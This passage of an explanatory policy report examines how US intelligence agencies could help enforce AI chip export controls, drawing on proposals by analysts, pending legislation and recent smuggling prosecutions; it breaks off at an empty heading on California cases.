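# How intelligence agencies can support the enforcement of AI chip export controls

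## AI chip export controls, their enforcers and the intelligence agencies

AI chip export controls are US government rules that limit which foreign buyers may obtain the processors used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading chips, and Taiwanese factories make most of them. US law treats the chips as dual-use goods because they have both civilian uses, such as running chatbots, and military ones, such as weapons research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the controls on dual-use goods, issues licences and investigates violations.

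The controls restrict access to semiconductors that could help China develop AI-powered military systems, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Since October 2022, BIS has also worked to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models, including civilian ones, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

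Controlled chips reach China despite the export controls. Officials use the term "diversion" for the movement of a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its export terms forbid. Typically, a front company orders the chips in its own name to hide the real buyer, then sends them through a third country. Such transshipment is often lawful, which makes unlawful cases hard to spot. Most diversion activity takes place in offices, warehouses and bank accounts outside the United States, where BIS has few staff. The intelligence agencies do most of their collecting abroad, which is why there is interest in what they could add to enforcement.

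### Which chips, and how the rules have changed

BIS defines a controlled chip by its performance, not its name. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Exporting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800.

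The first rule, in October 2022, also set a threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that kept the processing speed but had slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection threshold and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, which covered those versions. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had to restate this in May 2026 after exporters became unsure whether it still applied, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

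Their confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

In January 2026 the US government loosened its policy on chip exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews licence applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out the terms. Applicants must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American users, and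 that shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to US users. They must identify the downstream users and prevent resale and unauthorised remote access. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. The memo cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s.

The change complicates enforcement. An H200 in a Chinese data centre used to be strong evidence of smuggling. Now an investigator must find out whether a licence covered it and whether the licensed buyer still has it. Tang and Tran think the new conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China, where sellers can redirect them after import and shell companies (firms with no real business) can hide who benefits.

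The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes a gap that BIS itself had opened. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work across sites. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

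The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five countries because they carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The licence requirement may matter more for enforcement than the provisions on remote access. Before November, an exporter could send most orders to Kuala Lumpur without applying for a licence, so officials had no application to check against what they knew of the buyer. Now they will often have one before the chips leave.

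The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's forum for coordinating security policy. This authorship is unusual, and it shows that BIS does not always decide the chip controls it administers.

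### How BIS enforces the rules

The first step is licensing, in which officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review an application and can refuse it or attach conditions. By January 2026, processing times were the longest in more than thirty years, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026).

BIS also keeps lists of foreign parties, which Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Licenses Under the Export Administration Regulations* describes for exporters. Parties on the Entity List may not receive controlled items without a licence, and reviewers apply strict policies to any application. To add a party, officials need specific and articulable facts that give them reasonable cause to believe it threatens US security or foreign policy interests, and intelligence can supply such facts. The Unverified List covers parties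 whose reliability BIS could not confirm, often because a host government blocked an inspection. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can add a company to the Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and can move it to the Entity List after another 60 days.

Lists of names are easy to evade because a smuggler can register a new company faster than an agency can list it. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically covered the affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it a month later, after trade talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. Timura and Toussaint found that new Entity List designations had fallen sharply. Better intelligence on front companies has less effect when the government is reluctant to list them.

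BIS can act more quickly, without first publishing a rule, by using an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named customer, item or use. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, weeks before it published the general rule.

After a shipment, officials can make an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that the item is where, and with whom, it should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reports that the bureau completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries in a year, though that total covers every kind of controlled good. Checks in mainland China need the Chinese government's cooperation. Elsewhere, a determined smuggler can deceive officials. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial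 Intelligence* (2026) announced charges over AI servers bound for China. According to the analyst Jack Burnham in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), the defendants, who were connected with the server maker Super Micro, allegedly prepared warehouses full of fake products to fool US authorities.

BIS can impose a civil fine on violators without proving intent. The maximum per violation is about $377,700, according to the reference site PolicyRisk, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

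BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the 2025 figure. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, presented this as a transformation. But a single settlement can greatly change a year's total. Seagate alone paid $300 million in 2023, so the rise looks much larger when measured from 2024. The three settlements that Kessler named concerned chipmaking equipment, design software and automotive electronics. Established companies pay such fines because they have American business to protect, but a front company in a third country can dissolve instead of paying.

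### Money and staff

Burnham's CyberScoop article gave the right amount for federal spending on policing export controls, $122 million, but wrongly dated it to "all of 2025". Kessler gave $122 million as the budget of BIS's enforcement unit for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The unit had $86 million in fiscal 2024, and Congress funded fiscal 2025 through a stopgap law that largely carried earlier budgets forward.

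| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Positions | Officials abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $86 million | 247 | 12 (as of mid-2025) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | 25 | Kessler |
| 2027, requested | $301 million | 669 | 65 | Kessler |

The 2027 figures are a request, and the previous request fared poorly. For fiscal 2026, the administration sought an extra $106 million and 226 positions for enforcement. The unit received about $36 million and 52 positions more than in 2024. BIS has also not always made its case well. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), auditors found that the bureau had not documented how it arrived at the number of positions it requested.

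BIS's enforcement staff are overstretched. In mid-2025 it had about 150 criminal investigators for all dual-use goods. Its budget submission gave the average load per field agent as 23 cases in one passage and as 26 cases plus 19 leads in another. FBI and Homeland Security agents who work on similar matters typically handle six to ten. BIS also had 12 export control officers abroad, based in ten cities. Of the five countries that it would single out for diversion risk in November 2026, only Singapore had an officer based there, while Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil had none. BIS therefore gains most from intelligence that identifies the few cases most worth pursuing, because a large volume of unranked tips would add to its workload.

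### What the intelligence agencies collect, and who sets their priorities

The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 organisations. Commerce is not one of them, so BIS depends on IC members for secret information. The CIA recruits human sources abroad. The NSA intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery. The Treasury has an intelligence office that studies illicit finance, and the FBI combines intelligence work with criminal investigation.

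A source inside a brokerage could name the real buyer of a chip shipment, intercepted messages could reveal a delivery date, and imagery could show a data centre under construction where no licensed chips should be. These examples are inferences from the agencies' general missions. What the agencies actually collect on chip smuggling is classified.

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, barred US agencies from using signals intelligence to collect foreign commercial secrets for the competitive advantage of American companies, but allowed such collection to protect national security. Agencies can therefore collect these secrets to trace diverted chips, but not to help Nvidia compete with a foreign rival.

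Capacity is a harder constraint, because every agency has more possible targets than its linguists, analysts and satellites can cover. Agencies use the National Intelligence Priorities Framework to assign collectors, analysts and money. It ranks subjects and the foreign countries and groups to which each applies. The President approves the priorities with the advice of the National Security Council, and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the IC, maintains the ranking. The ranking is secret, so outsiders cannot tell where chip diversion stands in it. Chip diversion could also rank high as part of "Chinese technology" while the small trading companies that move the chips may receive almost no attention. Tang and Tran asked whether the IC is now the actor best placed to make enforcement credible, and left the question open.

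### The existing links

BIS's enforcement arm already relies, by its own account, on "all-source information", a combination of secret reporting, official records and public data. The arm's Office of Enforcement Analysis handles much of this material. In 2013, according to the BIS document *Strategic Intelligence Division (SID)*, one of the office's divisions ran the secretariat of the Information Triage Unit, an interagency body that came out of the Obama administration's export control reforms. The division gave BIS and its partners information on foreign buyers so that licensing officers could judge the risk of diversion. It is unconfirmed whether the unit still operates. The enforcement chapter of the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget submission does not mention it, which may mean that the unit has closed, changed its name or was simply left out.

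More is publicly known about the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which President Obama created by executive order in 2010 so that agencies would stop duplicating or spoiling one another's investigations. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), leads it, with deputies from Commerce and the FBI. According to ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations*, 24 agencies have representatives there, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence appoints a senior liaison. That official is the most direct standing connection between the intelligence community and export enforcement that the government has publicly described. ICE's page and a government data listing, *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*, suggest that the Center still existed in late 2025. In April of that year, two senators proposed establishing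 it in statute through the U.S. Senate's *S. 1490* (2025).

How much attention its host can spare is unclear. According to News From The States' *Fentanyl seizures plummeted*, the Homeland Security inspector general found that ICE's investigative hours on immigration rose by more than 1.7 million in fiscal 2025, while hours on fentanyl fell by 31 percent. It is reasonable to suspect a similar loss in export cases, but the audit concerned drugs and doesn't confirm one.

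The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, the youngest of these bodies, brings cases. The Justice Department and BIS launched it in February 2023 with the FBI, HSI and 14 US Attorneys' Offices, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. Its founders also promised closer ties with the intelligence community, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement and Prosecution Is Aim of New Strike Force*. The Strike Force survived the change of administration at least for a time. Pryor Cashman's *In the Strike Zone* still advised companies about it in mid-2025. Earlier that year, the Justice Department had closed a separate unit for corporate national-security cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *DOJ Narrows Export Work, Terminates Corporate Enforcement Unit* (2025). The Strike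 Force's status in 2026 is uncertain.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treated these arrangements as insufficient. It recommended that Commerce lead a new effort to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls worldwide. They would follow developments in AI computing to cover every country or region through which chips might be moving. Commerce could then increase end-use checks where the risk was high, especially in countries without a BIS officer. A companion recommendation concerned technical features that verify a chip's location. The plan set no budget or deadline, and it left open whether the effort needed a permanent joint unit, which several later proposals recommended.

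Collaboration between export control enforcers and intelligence agencies can be divided into four tasks. Mapping means identifying the people, front companies, freight firms and banks that move chips, how they are linked, and where the network is easiest to break. Estimating means working out how many chips are diverted and through which countries, with a realistic margin of error. These estimates help governments decide where to post officers and which countries to subject to licence requirements, even if they don't identify individual smugglers. Warning means giving an exporter, bank or customs officer specific information while the shipment can still be stopped, even if the information is not certain. Supporting cases means giving investigators leads they can use to build evidence that a court will accept, without exposing the source.

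## Proposals for giving intelligence agencies a standing role

Several analysts have proposed ways for intelligence officials to support BIS continuously instead of case by case, drawing on professional experience and public reporting. Nobody has published results from such an arrangement for AI chips, so the proposals show what might be practical and lawful, but not how many shipments the arrangement would stop.

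### How intelligence reaches BIS now

Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, set out the most detailed plan in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare. According to Chung, intelligence now reaches BIS in one-off products, such as an emailed report, a page in an official's briefing book, a phone call or an assessment of a past violation. Intelligence staff also help the teams that investigate particular companies, but those teams are temporary. Chung attributes this more to policy trade-offs inside the government than to a lack of technical capacity.

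Chung does not name any shipment that got through because a report came late, so the diagnosis rests on inside knowledge of how the agencies work. Grunewald and Fist (2025) reached a similar view from outside government in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They describe the Information Triage Unit as the channel between BIS and the intelligence agencies, and say it mainly informs licence reviews. Chung also writes about the unit in the present tense, which suggests it was still operating in 2025.

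Grunewald and Fist considered licence reviews largely irrelevant to chip smuggling, because the rules then banned advanced chips country by country and few companies applied for licences. That reasoning is now out of date. The 2026 rule changes bring many more sales into licensing, so a unit that checks applicants against secret reporting would see much more of the trade than it did in 2025.

Their explanation of why other sources of information fall short has held up better. Exporters have an incentive to know as little as possible about who ends up owning their chips, since they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Independent researchers were able to trace chips smuggled for Russia's war effort because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the hardware, but nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over evidence.

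### Chung's plan

Chung proposes that BIS first borrow about ten officials from the CIA, the NSA, the NGA and the Treasury's intelligence office. They would come from teams that already work on computing power and smuggling, and would sit with BIS's enforcement staff. Chung thinks the agencies could arrange this through memoranda of understanding, without new laws, powers or budgets. BIS has too few secure rooms and classified computers, so the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would lend both until Congress paid for permanent ones.

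A larger joint cell would follow in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which in Chung's view now does little more than keep agencies' investigations from interfering with each other. The cell would have targeting teams to identify the people and companies most worth gathering intelligence on, and a unit to vet foreign buyers. A third group would collect and analyse information with help from industry and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

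The cell would feed its findings into BIS's existing tools. Treasury analysts could compare suspicious payments with licence applications, so that licensing officers would learn of a buyer's suspicious payments before approving a sale. The targeting teams could also keep proposing companies with links to the Chinese government for the Unverified List. An exporter selling to a listed company must currently obtain a statement about the end user. Chung concedes that adversaries can easily game these statements, and adding companies to the list faster would not fix this problem.

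Intelligence could do more to help enforce the "50% rule" on affiliates of listed companies, because smugglers work hard to hide ownership. But BIS suspended that rule soon after Chung wrote.

Chung also proposes red-team exercises, in which officials play the adversary. They would use classified knowledge of Chinese buyers to work out how to get around a control, then report the weaknesses they found to the people who write the rules and assign investigators. This could expose methods that BIS has not thought of. It would not have helped much with the rental of chips abroad, because BIS's own published advice had allowed it, so officials could find that gap without classified knowledge and only had to decide to close it.

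Exporters and allies would receive sanitised intelligence, meaning secret reports with the sources and methods removed. It might describe how smugglers name their shell companies, which places they ship through and what they tend to order. Chung cites as a precedent the US release of intelligence on Russia's military build-up around Ukraine, which rallied allies and helped Ukraine prepare. The comparison is loose because those disclosures worked through publicity, whereas smugglers who learn that exporters are watching for a certain kind of company name can choose another.

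Chung proposes a standing arrangement for sharing intelligence on AI with allies. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already have channels, but they cover AI only narrowly. Chung would add the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Some governments will share information on smuggling privately when they fear a political or economic backlash for sharing it publicly, and Western allies also coordinated their Cold War technology controls quietly. The four added countries make chips or chipmaking machines, so they matter most for stopping China from building its own chip industry. Chung's list omits Malaysia and Singapore, through which finished chips often reach China despite the controls.

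### What Grunewald and Fist ask for

Grunewald and Fist want the intelligence agencies to do the four tasks of mapping, estimating, warning and supporting cases, and they list the search for weak points in chip distribution as a separate task. To make this happen, they propose that the Director of National Intelligence make export enforcement a top priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which would free more collectors and analysts. They also propose that the Director and the Commerce Secretary set up a joint team of BIS enforcement staff and intelligence analysts, probably in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center. Meanwhile, BIS could use the Information Triage Unit to request a wider range of intelligence, share it within the bureau and declassify some of it for industry.

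One case in their paper, which the news site The Information first reported, shows what such a team might add. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre to fool any Nvidia inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later. An official who checked the paperwork, or even visited the site, might have found nothing wrong. Intelligence agencies are equipped to collect the broker's communications with the buyer, which could have revealed the scheme.

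Chung's plan starts with detailees from intelligence agencies, while Grunewald and Fist put more weight on how high chip smuggling ranks among the agencies' priorities. Each proposal depends on the other. Detailees can only pass on what their agencies collect, so ten of them would soon run short of material if chip smuggling ranked low. If it ranked high but there were no detailees, the agencies could produce reports that do not answer BIS's questions.

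### The question the Institute for Security and Technology raised

Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to make enforcement credible. They argue that a flat ban mainly requires officials to find out whether a chip has crossed a border, while licences with conditions and limits on remote use require them to keep track of who is using the chips. Officials have to piece this together from shipments, cloud usage, middlemen and signals from the hardware. Tang and Tran suggest that credible enforcement may depend less on the formal rules than on the intelligence behind them.

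They do not design an organisation to do this work. The *AI Chip Export Control Initiative* page of their institute, the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a wider project to develop a framework for enforcement by several agencies.

Tang and Tran also point out that the government has not decided what the controls are for. It might want to slow China's technological progress, keep chips from the Chinese military, preserve an American lead or make Chinese firms dependent on American technology. The choice would change what the agencies collect. They would need to identify particular users to keep chips from the military, but they would need good counts of chips to slow China's overall progress. A high place in the priorities framework would not settle which of these comes first.

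### What Congress has considered

Congress directs the intelligence agencies partly through an annual intelligence authorisation act. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2026 would require the Director of National Intelligence to write a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, and would replace the Treasury's intelligence office with an Office of Economic Intelligence and Security. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) does not connect either measure with export enforcement. A negotiated intelligence authorisation act became law in December 2025 as part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

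Section 606 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's next bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would go further by placing an intelligence office inside the Commerce Department's headquarters by January 2028. The Director of National Intelligence would appoint its head and pay for its staff, who would serve for at least two years. The office would have classified communications, request intelligence on the Commerce Secretary's behalf and pass finished reports to the officials who need them.

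The office would resemble the permanent facilities Chung wants, but its main job would be counterintelligence, which means protecting Commerce from foreign spies. It would be part of the Secretary's office rather than BIS, and its director's listed duties do not include export controls. The office might give BIS faster access to intelligence, but not a team to track down smugglers.

Section 709 would require the Director to send the President and the congressional intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before Commerce grants a licence for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). The assessment would cover the recipient country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, any suspected transfers to them, and how the agencies would check compliance with the licence. The Senate Intelligence Committee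 explained in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it knew of no formal mechanism for getting such an assessment to the President and Congress before a major export.

Taken literally, section 709 applies to every licence, including the many that BIS's November 2026 rule will require for sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries. Analysts could spend much of their time assessing ordinary sales, and exporters would wait at least three months. The assessments would also miss smugglers who never apply for a licence.

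Two other sections cover intelligence sharing. Section 609 would make clear that the Director may share intelligence with federal agencies outside the intelligence community, removing any doubt that this includes Commerce. Section 701 would create a three-year NSA pilot to give sanitised reports to American AI companies and operators of critical AI infrastructure that serve the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. The companies could use the reports only to counter foreign misuse of American AI systems. The pilot could be a model for warning chip sellers, but as written it would exclude the foreign resellers that handle many of the chips.

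The Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a separate version on 20 July and listed no export-control measure among its published highlights. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence act as one of its divisions. It is unconfirmed whether sections 606 and 709 survived the negotiations.

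Even if negotiators dropped Section 709, the Director might still have to write the assessments it requires, because the committee's report separately directs the Director to write them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 told the executive branch to comply with all such directions in the two committees' reports. A similar statement for 2027 would keep the requirement in place.

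### Objections to a standing role

Chip smuggling would compete with other targets for collectors and analysts. The administration requested the same amount, $81.9 billion, for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026 and 2027, so a new priority would probably take resources from an existing one. The Senate's 2027 bill adds to the competition by calling on the Director to make foreign scam centres a national intelligence priority and creating a task force of up to 25 staff to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It includes no similar call to prioritise chip diversion.

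Chung replies that ten detailees who already work on the subject would make a real difference. Ten is a small number to lend, although their home teams would lose them. Help from ODNI is less certain. In 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee sought to reduce ODNI's staff, including its detailees, and to make the Director hand a task force's work to a single agency if it was unfinished after 540 days. A cell in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center could avoid the 540-day limit because Homeland Security Investigations runs the Center, but it might still need ODNI's secure rooms.

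BIS relies on companies to report suspicious buyers and possible violations, and they might also share less if they thought intelligence agencies would read what they disclosed. Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports separate from the process by which agencies choose what intelligence to collect, and having different BIS staff deal with industry and with the intelligence community. Inspectors general or independent reviewers could check that nobody misused company data.

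But a strict firewall would weaken the plan. If a server maker tells BIS that a new customer will not say where its servers are going, analysts need that customer's name to investigate. A more workable firewall might let BIS share facts about the foreign buyer but withhold the American company's prices, designs and other customers. Chung does not specify these terms, and companies would probably want them in writing.

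Agencies are also barred from commercial espionage. Executive Order 14086 still lets them trace diverted chips, but Chung describes a broader worry that intelligence work might inadvertently benefit some companies. Chung also says that legal grey areas make agencies slow to commit resources to export enforcement. Sharing intelligence is harder to reconcile with the ban than collecting it, because warning Nvidia but not a competitor could protect one company's business and leave the other exposed.

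Chung asks policymakers for clearer guidance. He proposes that the agencies collect intelligence abroad, map networks and vet foreign buyers, while BIS deals with American companies and acts on what the agencies find. Section 701 of the Senate bill contains a possible safeguard: it would forbid the NSA from choosing participants in a way that gives one company an advantage over another. BIS could apply the same principle to chip sellers by warning every company that might receive an order from a suspect buyer.

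The hardest objection to answer is that the Commerce Department must both promote American exports and restrict them. According to Chung, officials on the promotion side regularly object that broad restrictions hurt American companies, and this reportedly contributed to the decision to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Chung hopes better intelligence would ease the conflict by letting BIS target companies with demonstrable links to China's military or security services, but accepts that the conflict may remain.

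Even very precise targeting would not have removed the diplomatic motive for suspending the 50% rule, and the tariff on H200s bound for China gives the government a financial interest in their sale. Section 709 may address these competing interests better than a joint cell would, because its assessments would go to Congress and the President as well as informing the debate over a licence. Commerce could still approve a risky sale, but Congress would know what the agencies had advised.

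### The case for strengthening BIS or the rules first

Only one of Grunewald and Fist's six recommendations assigns a role to the intelligence agencies. The others would improve BIS's information by more open means. Under their proposed notification rule, anyone who moved more than 100 controlled items abroad, or sold them to a foreign owner, would have to tell BIS within a month. They think BIS could build the necessary database with its existing powers and budget. They also support the White House's request to raise BIS's total budget for fiscal 2026 from $191 million to $313 million, and expect the increase to pay for itself through fines.

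Location verification would use responses from the chips themselves to check where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a query and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted put the precision of early versions at a few hundred miles. That is too imprecise to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on, but good enough to flag chips that stop responding or turn up in the wrong country. Nvidia has developed such software, though in early 2026 it appeared to work only on the company's newer Blackwell chips.

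Insiders could also provide information. The U.S. Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report export violations. Grunewald and Fist point to the Securities and Exchange Commission's similar programme for financial fraud, which has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion. An employee of a freight firm or server distributor may know as much about a diverted shipment as an intelligence source would, and can usually testify about it openly.

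These measures would not replace intelligence, because a smuggler can file a false notification, a location check can show that a chip is missing without showing who took it, and informants come forward only when they choose to. But a detailed map of a smuggling network is of little use if no investigator is free to open a case. Chung agrees that BIS will eventually need more money and better systems, and presents intelligence support as partial relief in the meantime. The disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Ten detailees could help BIS's overstretched investigators immediately, but the bureau would need more investigators to act on the leads from a full joint cell.

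Other groups give priority to the export-control rules themselves. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed fifteen export-control measures before a House committee considered them in April 2026. American Compass, a conservative think tank, backed two bills that the committee approved. The Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips, passed by 42 votes to 0, and the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, passed by 36 to 8. Rules like these can reduce the amount of secret information that enforcement needs. For example, if every exported chip had to confirm its location, officials would not need a source inside a data centre to learn that chips were missing.

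Both are in the House's defence bill, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Even with location verification, a joint team would have to find out why a chip had stopped responding and who had it. Chung expects verification tools to make such a team more efficient and to spare companies some intrusive audits.

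## What prosecutions reveal, and how intelligence can support them

Court papers are the most detailed public record of how smugglers move AI chips, because agents and prosecutors have to give names, dates and payments to support a charge. Most of what they contain is still allegation. In a complaint, an agent swears to a judge that there is probable cause to believe someone committed a crime. In an indictment, a grand jury approves charges after hearing only the prosecution's side. A conviction requires a guilty plea or a guilty verdict at trial.

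### The southern Texas case

In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement of November 2025, BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025) wrote that a Hong Kong logistics company had conspired to obtain Nvidia chips illegally since about November 2023. A Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, partly with money from Chinese firms. Shipping records showed that the chips went on to mainland China and Hong Kong, some through Singapore and Malaysia.

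The Houston company's chips passed through an American logistics firm, and on 10 May 2025 agents interviewed the firm's representative. They learned that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on their way. Two days later a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand. Agents also searched export filings and found that the shipping company due to receive the pallets had been declaring shipments of "adapters" to Toronto. The agents removed about $30 million worth of equipment.

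The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods and offered $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly joined the conspiracy at this point by sending people to inspect the goods before the payment. One of Yuan's employees, who was already helping the agents or soon began to, reported a separate batch of 85 chips in the company's office. BIS intercepted those chips before they could be flown to Taiwan.

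Fox does not explain what first drew investigators to the Houston company. The outcome of the charge against Yuan is unconfirmed. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and the company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling chips over the same months. The department valued their exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more.

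### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Justice Department alleges that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. It says many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

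The Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports usually give that total as the value of the scheme, but prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted, all within a few weeks of April and May 2025. Prosecutors gave no figure in their announcement for how much of the rest reached China.

Super Micro's compliance staff became concerned as the orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would appear to have enough data-centre space. A Commerce Department inspection followed in December 2025. It is not publicly known whether the company's concerns, an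 informant or secret intelligence led investigators to the scheme. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that the accused deceived it.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026), and is awaiting trial.

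On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). The new indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, and links the shipments to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reported that Shao allegedly financed purchases and coordinated the onward shipments. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that Shao and Chang are both at large.

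### Two cases in California

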